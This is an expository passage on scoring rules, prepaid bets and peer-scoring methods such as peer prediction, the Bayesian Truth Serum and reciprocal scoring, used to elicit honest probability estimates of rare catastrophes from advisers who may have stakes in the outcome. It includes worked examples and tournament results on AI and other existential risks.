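Cowgill's solution is to have the adviser report her stake as well as her probability. In his main example, a manufacturer gains 1 by expanding its capacity if demand is high and loses 1 if demand is low. A division manager knows the probability p of high demand, and privately values expansion at θ, somewhere between 0 and 1. She reports both numbers. The firm expands if θ + p is at least 1, and she pays it 1 if it expands and demand turns out to be low. Her expected gain from expansion is θ − (1 − p), which is at least zero exactly when the rule says to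 expand, so she can't gain by lying.

Under this rule the decision depends on her stake. If θ is 0.8, the firm expands even when p is only 0.3, because it loses 0.4 on average from expanding but expects 0.7 from her in penalties. A firm may be content with that, but a regulator would presumably want to order the measure whenever the probability is at least 5%, whatever his adviser's stake. Cowgill's conditions rule this out, because they require the stake at which the decision-maker acts to change continuously with the credence.

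The regulator can come close if he pays what Cowgill calls *implementation rent*, the extra payment needed to make people report both their credences and their stakes honestly. Suppose the stake is between £900 and £1,100, and credences are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. The regulator orders the measure for nobody below 4% and for everybody above 5%. In between, the minimum stake he requires before ordering it falls steadily from £1,100 to £900. By Cowgill's formula, the rent averages £250. If he narrows the transition to between 4.9% and 5%, it averages £2,500. These sums are trivial beside a £10 million measure, but they grow in proportion to the range of possible stakes. If the adviser might secretly represent the company that would have to pay for the measure, that range could be £10 million, and even the wider transition would cost £12.5 million.

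A decision-maker may therefore prefer a less responsive rule. In a second version of Cowgill's example, where more optimistic managers also tend to have larger stakes, the firm earns about 7.1% more by adjusting its rule to reduce the rent than by paying the full rent for the rule it would otherwise choose. Cowgill sets no limit on what the adviser may have to pay or receive, so real schemes would probably cost more.

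### When the forecast decides which outcome anyone sees

So far the adviser has forecast something that everyone will observe whether or not the regulator acts, such as the height of a flood. But if the regulator drains a reservoir, nobody will learn whether the dam would have failed. Even an adviser with no stake may then misreport, because her forecast affects which of her claims anyone can check.

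*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The latest public forecast puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company will choose whichever option looks better after her report, and will pay her for improving on the public forecast for that option. If she is honest, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

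In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if a decision-maker chooses an action without randomness, no score can strictly reward honesty about every option, because he never tests the forecasts for the ones he rejects. They proposed a score for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. If that reported chance is p, the expert receives 2p − p² if the option succeeds and loses p² if it fails. An honest expert expects to earn p², so she earns most when the best option is chosen. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend this approach to other decision rules. They call a score "quasi-strictly proper" if it strictly rewards honesty about the options that might be taken, even if the expert can say anything about the rest.

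This weaker standard would be enough for the reservoir. If the adviser had no stake, the regulator could pay her by the Brier score when he leaves the reservoir full and a flat 95.25% of S when he drains it. The flat fee equals what an honest adviser with a credence of 5% would expect from the score. If her credence was lower than 5%, she would expect to earn more than the fee by reporting it truthfully. If it was higher, she would expect to earn less than the fee by claiming it was below 5%. But the regulator would not learn how far above 5% her credence was.

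Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who wants honest probabilities for every option must give each one some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts say. He then divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had of being picked, so that rarely chosen options count for more when they do come up. The chance can be tiny, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that he may end up taking the option he likes least.

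This is unacceptable for disasters. If the adviser says the dam has a 60% chance of failing, the regulator would have to hold a lottery and, if the wrong ticket came up, leave the dam as it was, with people living below it. If that ticket had a one in a thousand chance of coming up, the average cost by his values would be only about £110,000, but he couldn't spread that over many decisions, and the people below the dam would have good reason to object to being put in danger to keep an expert honest. He would probably break his promise if the ticket came up, and an adviser who expected this would know that nobody was going to test her forecast. Dividing her score by one in a thousand would also multiply it by a thousand, and few advisers could bear such a risk.

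Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation. It shows that he can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how good a result to expect from it. He can't also reward honesty about the probability of a particular outcome, because the expert would start to favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Under the Brier score, for instance, she would earn a perfect score for recommending an option that was certain to end in disaster, but not for one with a 5% risk.

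The schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. For example, if the expert reports probability p of success, Othman and Sandholm's score is the same as selling her 2p shares that each pay 1 if the project succeeds, for a total price of p². Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who did would profit if it went badly.

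Giving an adviser who has a stake a share of the regulator's losses would also help. If she bore one part in 6,000 of them, she would lose £33,333 if the disaster struck without the measure, and £1,667 if the regulator ordered it. At a credence of 2%, ordering it would cost her £1,000 more on average than not ordering it, which cancels her stake. She would risk far less than the £322,000 or £1.07 million that the scores require but, as with the scores, she would still ask for the measure if her credence was a little below 5%, even though the regulator would not want it. A share ten times as large would make her recommend what the regulator wanted at any credence up to 4.7%, but could cost her £333,333.

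### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can alter the probability it describes. If people believe a forecast of high inflation, they may buy goods early and push prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true probability drift a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. He proves that no strictly proper score then makes honesty optimal unless the probability is exactly 0, 50% or 100%. Under the Brier score, an expert who starts with a probability q should report

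q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or zero if this is negative, as long as α is below one half. With q at 2%, a drift of only 2% is enough to make her say 1%, and with a drift of 4% she says zero. She understates because a lower forecast makes the event rarer, and rare events are easier to score well on.

Disaster warnings more often make the event less likely, since people who hear them take precautions. The same algebra then gives the opposite result. If each extra point on the forecast cuts the probability by a fiftieth of a point, the expert should say 2.9%. Chan derives overstatement of small probabilities from a different assumption, that extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The public might welcome an adviser's incentive to exaggerate when her warning will make people safer, and Chan admits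 that it can be unclear what should count as manipulation.

Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a fixed salary and penalise her if an audit finds that she misreported. Because her pay no longer depends on the outcome, she has no reason to influence it. This assumes that auditors are more likely to catch larger lies, which, as he says, requires them to know something about the true probability. If the chance of being caught is the square of the gap, as in his simulations, an adviser with a £1,000 stake who says 5% instead of 2% is caught 0.09% of the time, and the penalty needed to deter her is again £1.1 million. Audits would be much more effective if she had written her real estimate of 2% in an email.

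### Experts who dislike risk

The proof that scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the expert cares only about her average payment. But most people prefer a certain payment to a gamble with the same average. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) shows that such an expert moves her report towards 50%, and that she moves it further the more she dislikes risk. She accepts a slightly lower payment in the likely case to reduce her loss in the unlikely one.

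For the logarithmic score they give a formula. If α now measures how much the expert dislikes risk and b is the size of the payment, she reports

1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(1 + αb))).

Under the £82,000 payment that the adviser's stake called for, an expert with no stake who would pay about £10,000 to avoid a coin toss for £100,000 reports a credence of 2% as 3.4%. A very cautious expert, who would pay about £50,000 to avoid the toss, reports it as 12.5%, and the regulator orders a measure that perhaps neither of them wants. With more than two possible outcomes, a decision-maker who takes the reports literally can even back a project when the forecaster is more pessimistic about it and reject it when she is more optimistic.

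In this formula a smaller payment makes the report more accurate, but the regulator needs large payments to outweigh a stake, and those distort a cautious expert's report the most. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller discuss adjusting the score to the expert's attitude to risk, which the regulator would have to measure, and paying her in lottery tickets, so that her score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. With lottery tickets, she does best to maximise that chance however much she dislikes risk. As in forecasting contests, though, a lottery rules out the logarithmic score, and under the Brier score the prize must be worth 1,111 times as much to her as the measure. For a cautious adviser with a £1,000 stake, that means a prize of well over £1.1 million, because each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before.

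## Why do the usual rewards for accuracy fail for catastrophic risks?

The payment schemes described so far work only if someone observes the outcome and pays the adviser. With catastrophic risks, this can go wrong in four ways.

### Four ways to lose the answer

The outcome may be known too late for the reward to work. An adviser who states the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 will probably not live to collect her reward. Even if she expects to, £1,000 in 2100 is worth only about £110 to her today at a discount rate of 3% a year. The regulator can't wait that long either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to settle, by which time it may be too late to act.

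The disaster may also remove the payer or make the payment worthless. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy at the end of it. If the firm goes bankrupt, he can't pay. The respondent therefore cares about being accurate only if the firm survives, and she does best to report zero. With a Brier payment of up to S, she expects

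S(1 − q)(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = 0 even if her credence q is 60%. If money kept a fraction w of its value after the disaster, her best report would be wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w at one tenth, a credence of 2% becomes a report of 0.2%. Lehmann thinks a pandemic that caused a global catastrophe would have a similar effect, because experts would not find a reward after it very motivating.

Protective action can prevent the disaster and so make the forecast impossible to test. Suppose the regulator orders the measure whenever the report is at least 5%, the measure always works, and he then counts the absence of a disaster against the adviser's forecast. Her penalty for saying exactly 5% is only 0.0025. An adviser with no stake would then say 5% whenever her credence was above about 0.25%, whether it was 1% or 60%. The flat fee described in the previous section removes this incentive, but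 the forecast still can't be tested.

Finally, experts cannot build a track record on a disaster that can happen only once. If one expert puts the risk over a century at 2% and another at 0.02%, a century without the disaster is almost equally likely on either view (98% against 99.98%), so it barely favours the second expert. Scores on rare events also make people who expect nothing to happen look more skilled than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risks that have been settled so far. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen.

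### Scoring only some of the answers

Sometimes a decision-maker could find out the truth, but only at great expense. Lehmann points out that a strictly proper score rewards honesty even if there is only a chance that it will be used. For example, a funder could ask for the probability that each of ten studies will replicate, then repeat one chosen at random. This multiplies the expected payment for every possible report by the same number, so the honest report is still the best one.

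But the incentive shrinks by the same factor. When the adviser's credence was 2%, a Brier payment of about £1.1 million was enough to outweigh her £1,000 stake. If the regulator scores only one report in a hundred, he needs a payment of £111 million, or £8.2 million with the logarithmic score.

The chance that a forecast is scored must also not depend on the report or the outcome. A regulator who asks for the probability that each of a hundred dams has a hidden crack can meet this condition by draining one at random and inspecting it. In the bankruptcy example, the chance of payment is zero if the firm fails, so the proof no longer applies. Human extinction has the same problem, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

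### Test questions with known answers

A decision-maker who can't score experts on the disaster question can score them on other questions. Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* uses test questions from the experts' own field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high figures that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true value. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below her low figures, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high figures.

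An expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much as she did, purely by chance. Suppose there are ten questions, and the true values that fall inside her ranges are spread evenly. If one true value falls below her range, eight inside and one above, she scores about 0.83. If three fall below, four inside and three above, she scores about 0.002. The method multiplies this score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and ignores any expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff. Informativeness varies much less than accuracy, so accuracy largely determines the weights.

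Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, use an example to explain why they don't simply use ordinary scores. Two forecasters each make 1,000 rain forecasts, using the same ten probabilities equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains 1% of the time, and when he gives one above 50%, it rains 99% of the time. His probabilities are badly wrong, but his Brier score is nearly twice as good because he separates wet days from dry ones so well. A strictly proper score rewards both forecasters for being honest, but it doesn't show whose probabilities a regulator can take literally.

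Nane and Cooke analysed 49 studies, in which 526 experts made 6,761 forecasts of quantities whose true values are known. Far too many true values fell near or beyond the ends of the experts' ranges, so the experts were overconfident. The table shows the median result across the studies for three ways of using each expert panel.

| Method | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Average error of the middle figure |
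|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Cooke's weights, set separately for each question | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |
| Only the expert with the smallest errors | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

Cooke's weights do better than equal weights on all three measures. But Nane and Cooke tuned the weights on the same questions they used to judge them, and they say accuracy usually falls modestly on new questions.

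An adviser with a stake in the outcome can still earn her weight by answering test questions honestly, then misreport on the disaster question. To discourage this, the organisers could include test questions that she can't tell apart from the real one, such as questions about unpublished inspection results at other dams. If she exaggerated on those too, her answers would be given less weight. This works for dams, but there are no earlier cases of human extinction to ask about.

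It is also unclear whether skill on short-run questions carries over to long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed the tournament's estimates very little. The choice of test questions could matter more. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Superforecasters were closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. An organiser who tested only AI forecasts would therefore give more weight to the specialists, who were more worried about extinction from AI.

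### Breaking a long question into short ones

Another approach is to score forecasts of events in the next few years that would change the estimate of a distant risk. Karger and colleagues recommend mixing questions that are easy to settle but may not matter much with questions that clearly matter but are hard to settle.

Suppose an adviser's estimate of a disaster is u, and an early warning sign has a probability c of appearing. Her estimate will be u₁ if the sign appears and u₀ if it doesn't. To be consistent, she must have

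u = cu₁ + (1 − c)u₀.

For example, if an adviser sees a 10% chance of a sign that would raise her estimate to 11%, and her estimate would otherwise be 1%, her overall estimate is 2%. *Conditional trees* link several such questions, so that later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried this with the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely these events were and how much each would change their estimates. On a shorter list, 11 experts did the same. The researchers measured how much of a person's uncertainty a question would remove on average, which amounts to

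[H(u) − cH(u₁) − (1 − c)H(u₀)] / H(u),

where H(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u). A question scores well only if its answer is in doubt and would change the estimate a lot.

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The table shows some individual results.

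| Event | Settled by | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| A computer passes a particular Turing test (website question) | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
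| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Even the best of these questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, and the most informative ones take decades to settle. The samples were very small. The 3.6% in the first row depends heavily on one superforecaster, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By that person's estimates, the question would remove 25% of the uncertainty. Between two surveys less than a year apart, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, almost entirely because two people changed their minds.

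An adviser with a stake can still exaggerate the part of her forecast that nobody will check. In the warning-sign example, she could honestly give the sign a 10% chance of appearing but claim that it would raise her estimate of the risk to 41%, which makes her overall estimate 5%. If the sign then failed to appear, her own numbers would put the risk at 1%, and the regulator could stop any measure still under way. She could avoid this by instead exaggerating the risk without the sign, putting it at 4.3%. Her stated risk would then hardly fall, and no early event would contradict her.

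### Bets paid in advance

A prepaid bet avoids the problem that a disaster could leave no one to pay the reward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

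If Yudkowsky's credence in losing the world this way is q, he gains on average when $100 is more than $200 × (1 − q), so when q is above 50%. Caplan gains when his own credence is below 50%. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030. At a real interest rate of r, over 13 years, Yudkowsky gains when

q > 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

At 2% interest, Yudkowsky needs a credence of only 35% in the catastrophe to gain from the bet. If he also values the publicity at $30, 16% is enough. If Caplan thinks there is a 90% chance that Yudkowsky will pay and could earn 2% elsewhere, he gains only if his own credence is below 28%.

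The bet may reveal even less than this. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 elsewhere, he wouldn't have to repay that loan after the end of the world either. So whatever his credence, he should prefer the bet only if the loan's real interest rate is above about 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Likewise, if Caplan would otherwise have saved the money, his savings would be as worthless after extinction as his winnings. He calls the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

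Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second bet, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. This amounts to a loan at a real interest rate of about 19% a year or more. Anyone who could borrow at a lower rate would have no financial reason to accept, so Colbourn's acceptance suggests that he couldn't, or that he wanted to make a public point. Caplan adds that he has never met anyone who both predicts doom from AI and claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% would still see a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

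A regulator could turn prepaid bets into a strictly proper payment. If the adviser reports p, he pays her S(p − p²/2) now, and she repays Sp if the date passes without the disaster. Ignoring interest, she expects to gain

S(qp − p²/2),

which is highest when p = q. With S at £1 million, an honest report of 2% earns £19,800 now and costs £20,000 later if all goes well. But over 13 years, the difference between a credence of 2% and one of 5% has the same effect on her best report as a difference of about 0.24 percentage points in her annual interest rate. The regulator is unlikely to know that rate so precisely. Prepaid bets could therefore distinguish someone who expects doom from someone who scoffs at it, provided neither is comparing the bet with a loan or savings, but they can't measure small risks.

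### Records that an ignorant forecaster can fake

A good record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. Someone who says "zero" about fifty unrelated disasters, each with a 2% chance, has a 36% chance of being right every time. In Cooke's method, an expert could earn an excellent accuracy score without knowing any of the answers, by giving absurdly high figures for some questions and absurdly low ones for others so that the right share of true values fell in each part of her ranges. Her ranges would be uninformative, though, and the organisers would probably notice.

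In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. Foster later gave a simpler method. Each day the forecaster checks her record for every probability from 0% to 100%. If it has rained on about the right share of the days when she gave one of them, she gives it again. Otherwise there are two neighbouring probabilities where it rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. She chooses between them at random, more often picking the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain makes her record worse if she gave the lower one and better if she gave the higher one. A dry day does the reverse, and on average the two effects nearly cancel.

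Alvaro Sandroni, later working with Wojciech Olszewski, showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Their results cover any test that depends only on the forecasts and the events so far, and that nearly always passes an expert who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can also pass such a test with high probability, however events turn out, by choosing her forecasts at random in a suitable way. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses how nature behaves. If the forecaster knew his choice, she could announce the true probabilities and nearly always pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, then implies that one random strategy does almost as well against every choice he could make.

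These results prove that such a strategy exists, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Foster and Vohra's forecaster also needs a long series of outcomes to learn from, which disasters don't provide. Nobody seems to have shown that real forecasters cheat in this way. In 2009 Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass, but no such test is guaranteed to give a result by a fixed date.

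Calibration is also easier to fake than a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is calibrated, but an expert who can tell wet days from dry ones will have a better Brier score. But the regulator may not know what score a real expert would get on his questions unless he has one to compare the adviser with.

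## Can experts be scored against one another instead?

A decision-maker who will never learn the outcome can still reward experts by comparing their reports with one another, a method called *peer scoring*. It can cover questions that no outcome would settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. The difficulty is rewarding an expert for revealing what she knows rather than for repeating what she expects the others to say.

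### Simple agreement

The simplest scheme pays two people if their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for giving it the same label. It was a cheap way to label pictures, but Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

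The hydrologist whose honest forecast was 1 metre has the same problem if the regulator pays her for being close to the forecast of a colleague with equally good evidence of his own. She expects the river to rise 1 metre above its usual peak, so she expects his signal to be about 1 metre and his honest forecast about 0.5, and she reports 0.5. If he reasons the same way, she should report a lower number still, as she did when she was protecting her reputation, until both give the same number whatever they have seen.

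### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which rewards an expert for how well her reported evidence predicts a colleague's report. Suppose one dam in five is unsafe. An inspector finds a suspicious crack in 40% of unsafe dams and 5% of sound ones, and her colleague independently has the same chances. If she finds a crack, she thinks the dam is 67% likely to be unsafe. But she thinks her colleague is only 28% likely to find a crack, so she would say "no crack" if the regulator paid them for agreeing.

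Under peer prediction, the regulator turns an inspector's answer into a forecast of her colleague's answer. If she says "crack", he enters a 28% chance that the colleague will also say "crack". If she says "no crack", he enters 10%. He then pays her according to the forecast's Brier score. With a maximum payment of 1, an inspector who found a crack expects 0.80 if she says so and 0.76 if she hides it. One who found nothing expects 0.91 if she tells the truth and 0.88 if she lies.

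The regulator needs to know all the probabilities in this example, and for an unprecedented catastrophe nobody does. Honesty is also an inspector's best strategy only if the other inspector is honest. The two would do best by reporting "no crack" for every dam, which earns each of them 0.99, compared with an average of 0.90 if both are honest.

Gao and colleagues (2014) found this kind of coordination in an experiment that Lehmann describes. Online workers who played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly soon settled on false reports that paid better, and they were less truthful than workers on a fixed fee. Coordination was easy because the players saw the possible payments and had many rounds to learn. Honest reporting also took no effort, so the rewards could not improve reports by encouraging effort. Later designers found ways to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, usually by asking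 each person several questions. But no scheme that relies only on the reports can distinguish honest experts from a group that has agreed to say the opposite of what it believes.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which doesn't require the decision-maker to know the probabilities himself. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An expert who gives answer k scores

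log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of experts who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of the shares they predicted for it, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are *surprisingly common*, meaning more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards her for predicting the others' answers accurately, with a weight α that the organiser chooses. This second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

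Suppose many inspectors examine the same dam, with the same chances of finding a crack as before. Those who find a crack predict that 28% of the others will find one too, and those who find none predict 10%. The table shows the first term of the score if everyone is honest.

| The dam is | Share who say "crack" | Average prediction for "crack" | Score for "crack" | Score for "no crack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
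| Unsafe | 40% | 15% | +0.98 | −0.32 |
| Sound | 5% | 10% | −0.72 | +0.06 |

An inspector who has found a crack expects to score 0.41 for reporting it and −0.19 for hiding it. One who has found nothing expects 0.01 for the truth and −0.49 for inventing a crack. Honest answers have the higher expected score because each inspector takes her own finding as evidence of what others found, so she expects her answer to be more common than the others expect it to be. If the dam is unsafe, "crack" scores better even though most inspectors say "no crack", so the method can reward a well-informed minority whose answer would be lost in the median.

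The method assumes that experts would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, but Lehmann notes that people in published forecasting datasets often start from very different opinions. It also needs a fixed list of answers, so a regulator would have to ask about bands such as "below 1%" and "1–5%". It can also produce odd results. In a study of long-term energy prices, experts scored well if they predicted that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 51%, but badly if they predicted a rise of 26–50%.

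In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, the experimenters told people that honesty would pay best, so the experiments did not test the method's incentives. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments (2013), people earned a little for every name they claimed to recognise, and some of the names were made up. This led people to exaggerate, but promising them that honesty would pay best almost eliminated the exaggeration. The promise is true only if everyone else is honest and the method's assumptions hold, and experts who discovered that it was false might stop believing it.

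### Scoring against a combined forecast

Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017 that organisers score each forecaster against a combination of the group's forecasts, such as the average. An average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, so it may be the best available substitute for the truth.

But an average of honest forecasts is too cautious, as the earlier example of a thousand hydrologists showed. If the hydrologist expects a peak of 1 metre, she expects the others' average forecast to be about 0.5 metres, so she does best to report 0.5. The regulator can remove this incentive by doubling the average before he scores her against it. If the others are honest, the doubled average will be almost exactly right, and she does best to report 1. Forecasters call this kind of correction *extremizing*.

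Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, found that the correction matters in practice. They scored forecasts by AI language models against an extremized combination of other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on the eventual outcomes, and predicted the models' later performance almost as well as Brier scores did, whereas simple averages and medians could perform poorly. The method could save months of waiting for outcomes. However, they applied it to existing forecasts, which no model had made in order to score well against the others, so the study shows that the scores can measure skill but does not test whether they encourage honesty.

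Extremizing can go wrong for rare disasters, because the usual method moves a probability away from 50%. In the earlier example, independent evidence had raised each of two experts' estimates from 1% to 8%, and the correct combined figure was about 43%. A regulator who extremized their 8% by squaring the odds would get about 0.75%. An expert who expects this has a reason to understate the risk.

The evidence on unlikely events is still encouraging. Lehmann reports a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which people judged low-probability events more accurately when the researchers scored them against a combined forecast than when they received no reward for accuracy, and about as accurately as people who received Brier scores. In earlier work on two forecasting tournaments, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock identified skilled forecasters sooner by also scoring unsettled questions this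 way. In one tournament, though, scores against the combined forecast barely predicted accuracy.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a version for questions that nobody can settle. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team, and earns more the closer she gets. She expects the other team to be skilled and conscientious, so her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth.

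Karger and colleagues acknowledge that other equilibria are possible. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could agree on zero without thinking, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too. This argument is less convincing for the scheme as proposed, because one careful person in a team of twelve hardly moves the team's median.

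A forecaster may also ignore evidence that she thinks the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. A larger team doesn't help with evidence that only one person could have, such as what an inspector saw inside a dam.

Their proof that forecasters will be honest assumes that the forecasters start with no opinion about the answer, but the hydrologist does start with one. Suppose she and all the others value being right as much as being close to the group average. By the formula Karger and colleagues use for a forecaster's motives, she will then forecast 0.67 metres instead of 1. If closeness to the average matters ten times as much to them as being right, she will forecast 0.17 metres. A larger prize may make forecasters work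 harder, but it also gives them more reason to shift their forecasts towards prior opinion.

In their first study, Karger and colleagues recruited people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed checks. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th (a value they thought the true figure had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the five most accurate forecasters won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, a random draw decided the winners. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

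| Group | People | Error of the middle figure | Error of all five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Participants scored against the panel were as accurate as those scored on outcomes on the first measure (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the group with random prizes. But Lehmann points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the two groups weren't predicting each other. The participants were predicting proven forecasters whom the researchers scored on actual outcomes, an incentive no panel can have on a question about extinction.

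The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020 they spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought the best combination, which included compulsory masks, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

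Karger and colleagues see the agreement between the teams as evidence that the method gives stable answers. But the teams may have agreed because they had read the same epidemiological models. They also made the same mistake of forecasting too few deaths. Their median forecast for 2020, assuming no change in policy, was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

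After the tournament, 19 of the participants completed an anonymous survey. Seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of 15%. The sample is small, and respondents may have understated how much they misreported, but the survey suggests that even proven forecasters with no obvious stake don't always report their exact beliefs under reciprocal scoring.

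### The 2022 tournament on existential risks

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament on existential risks, which ran from June to October with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, participants gave their own probabilities for events after 2030 and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers scored them on how well they predicted those answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that participants could earn money by persuading others and by forecasting events that could lead to extinction, so most of the payments did not depend on whether humanity survived.

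The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table gives their median estimates for 2100, and those of the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | People | AI causes a catastrophe | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% |
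| Superforecasters best at predicting others | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

A regulator willing to act on a 1% chance of extinction would act if he used the experts' median but not if he used the superforecasters'. An adviser who expected him to score her against one of these groups would do best to report roughly that group's figure, whatever she believed. He therefore can't use reciprocal scoring to decide which group should be the reference.

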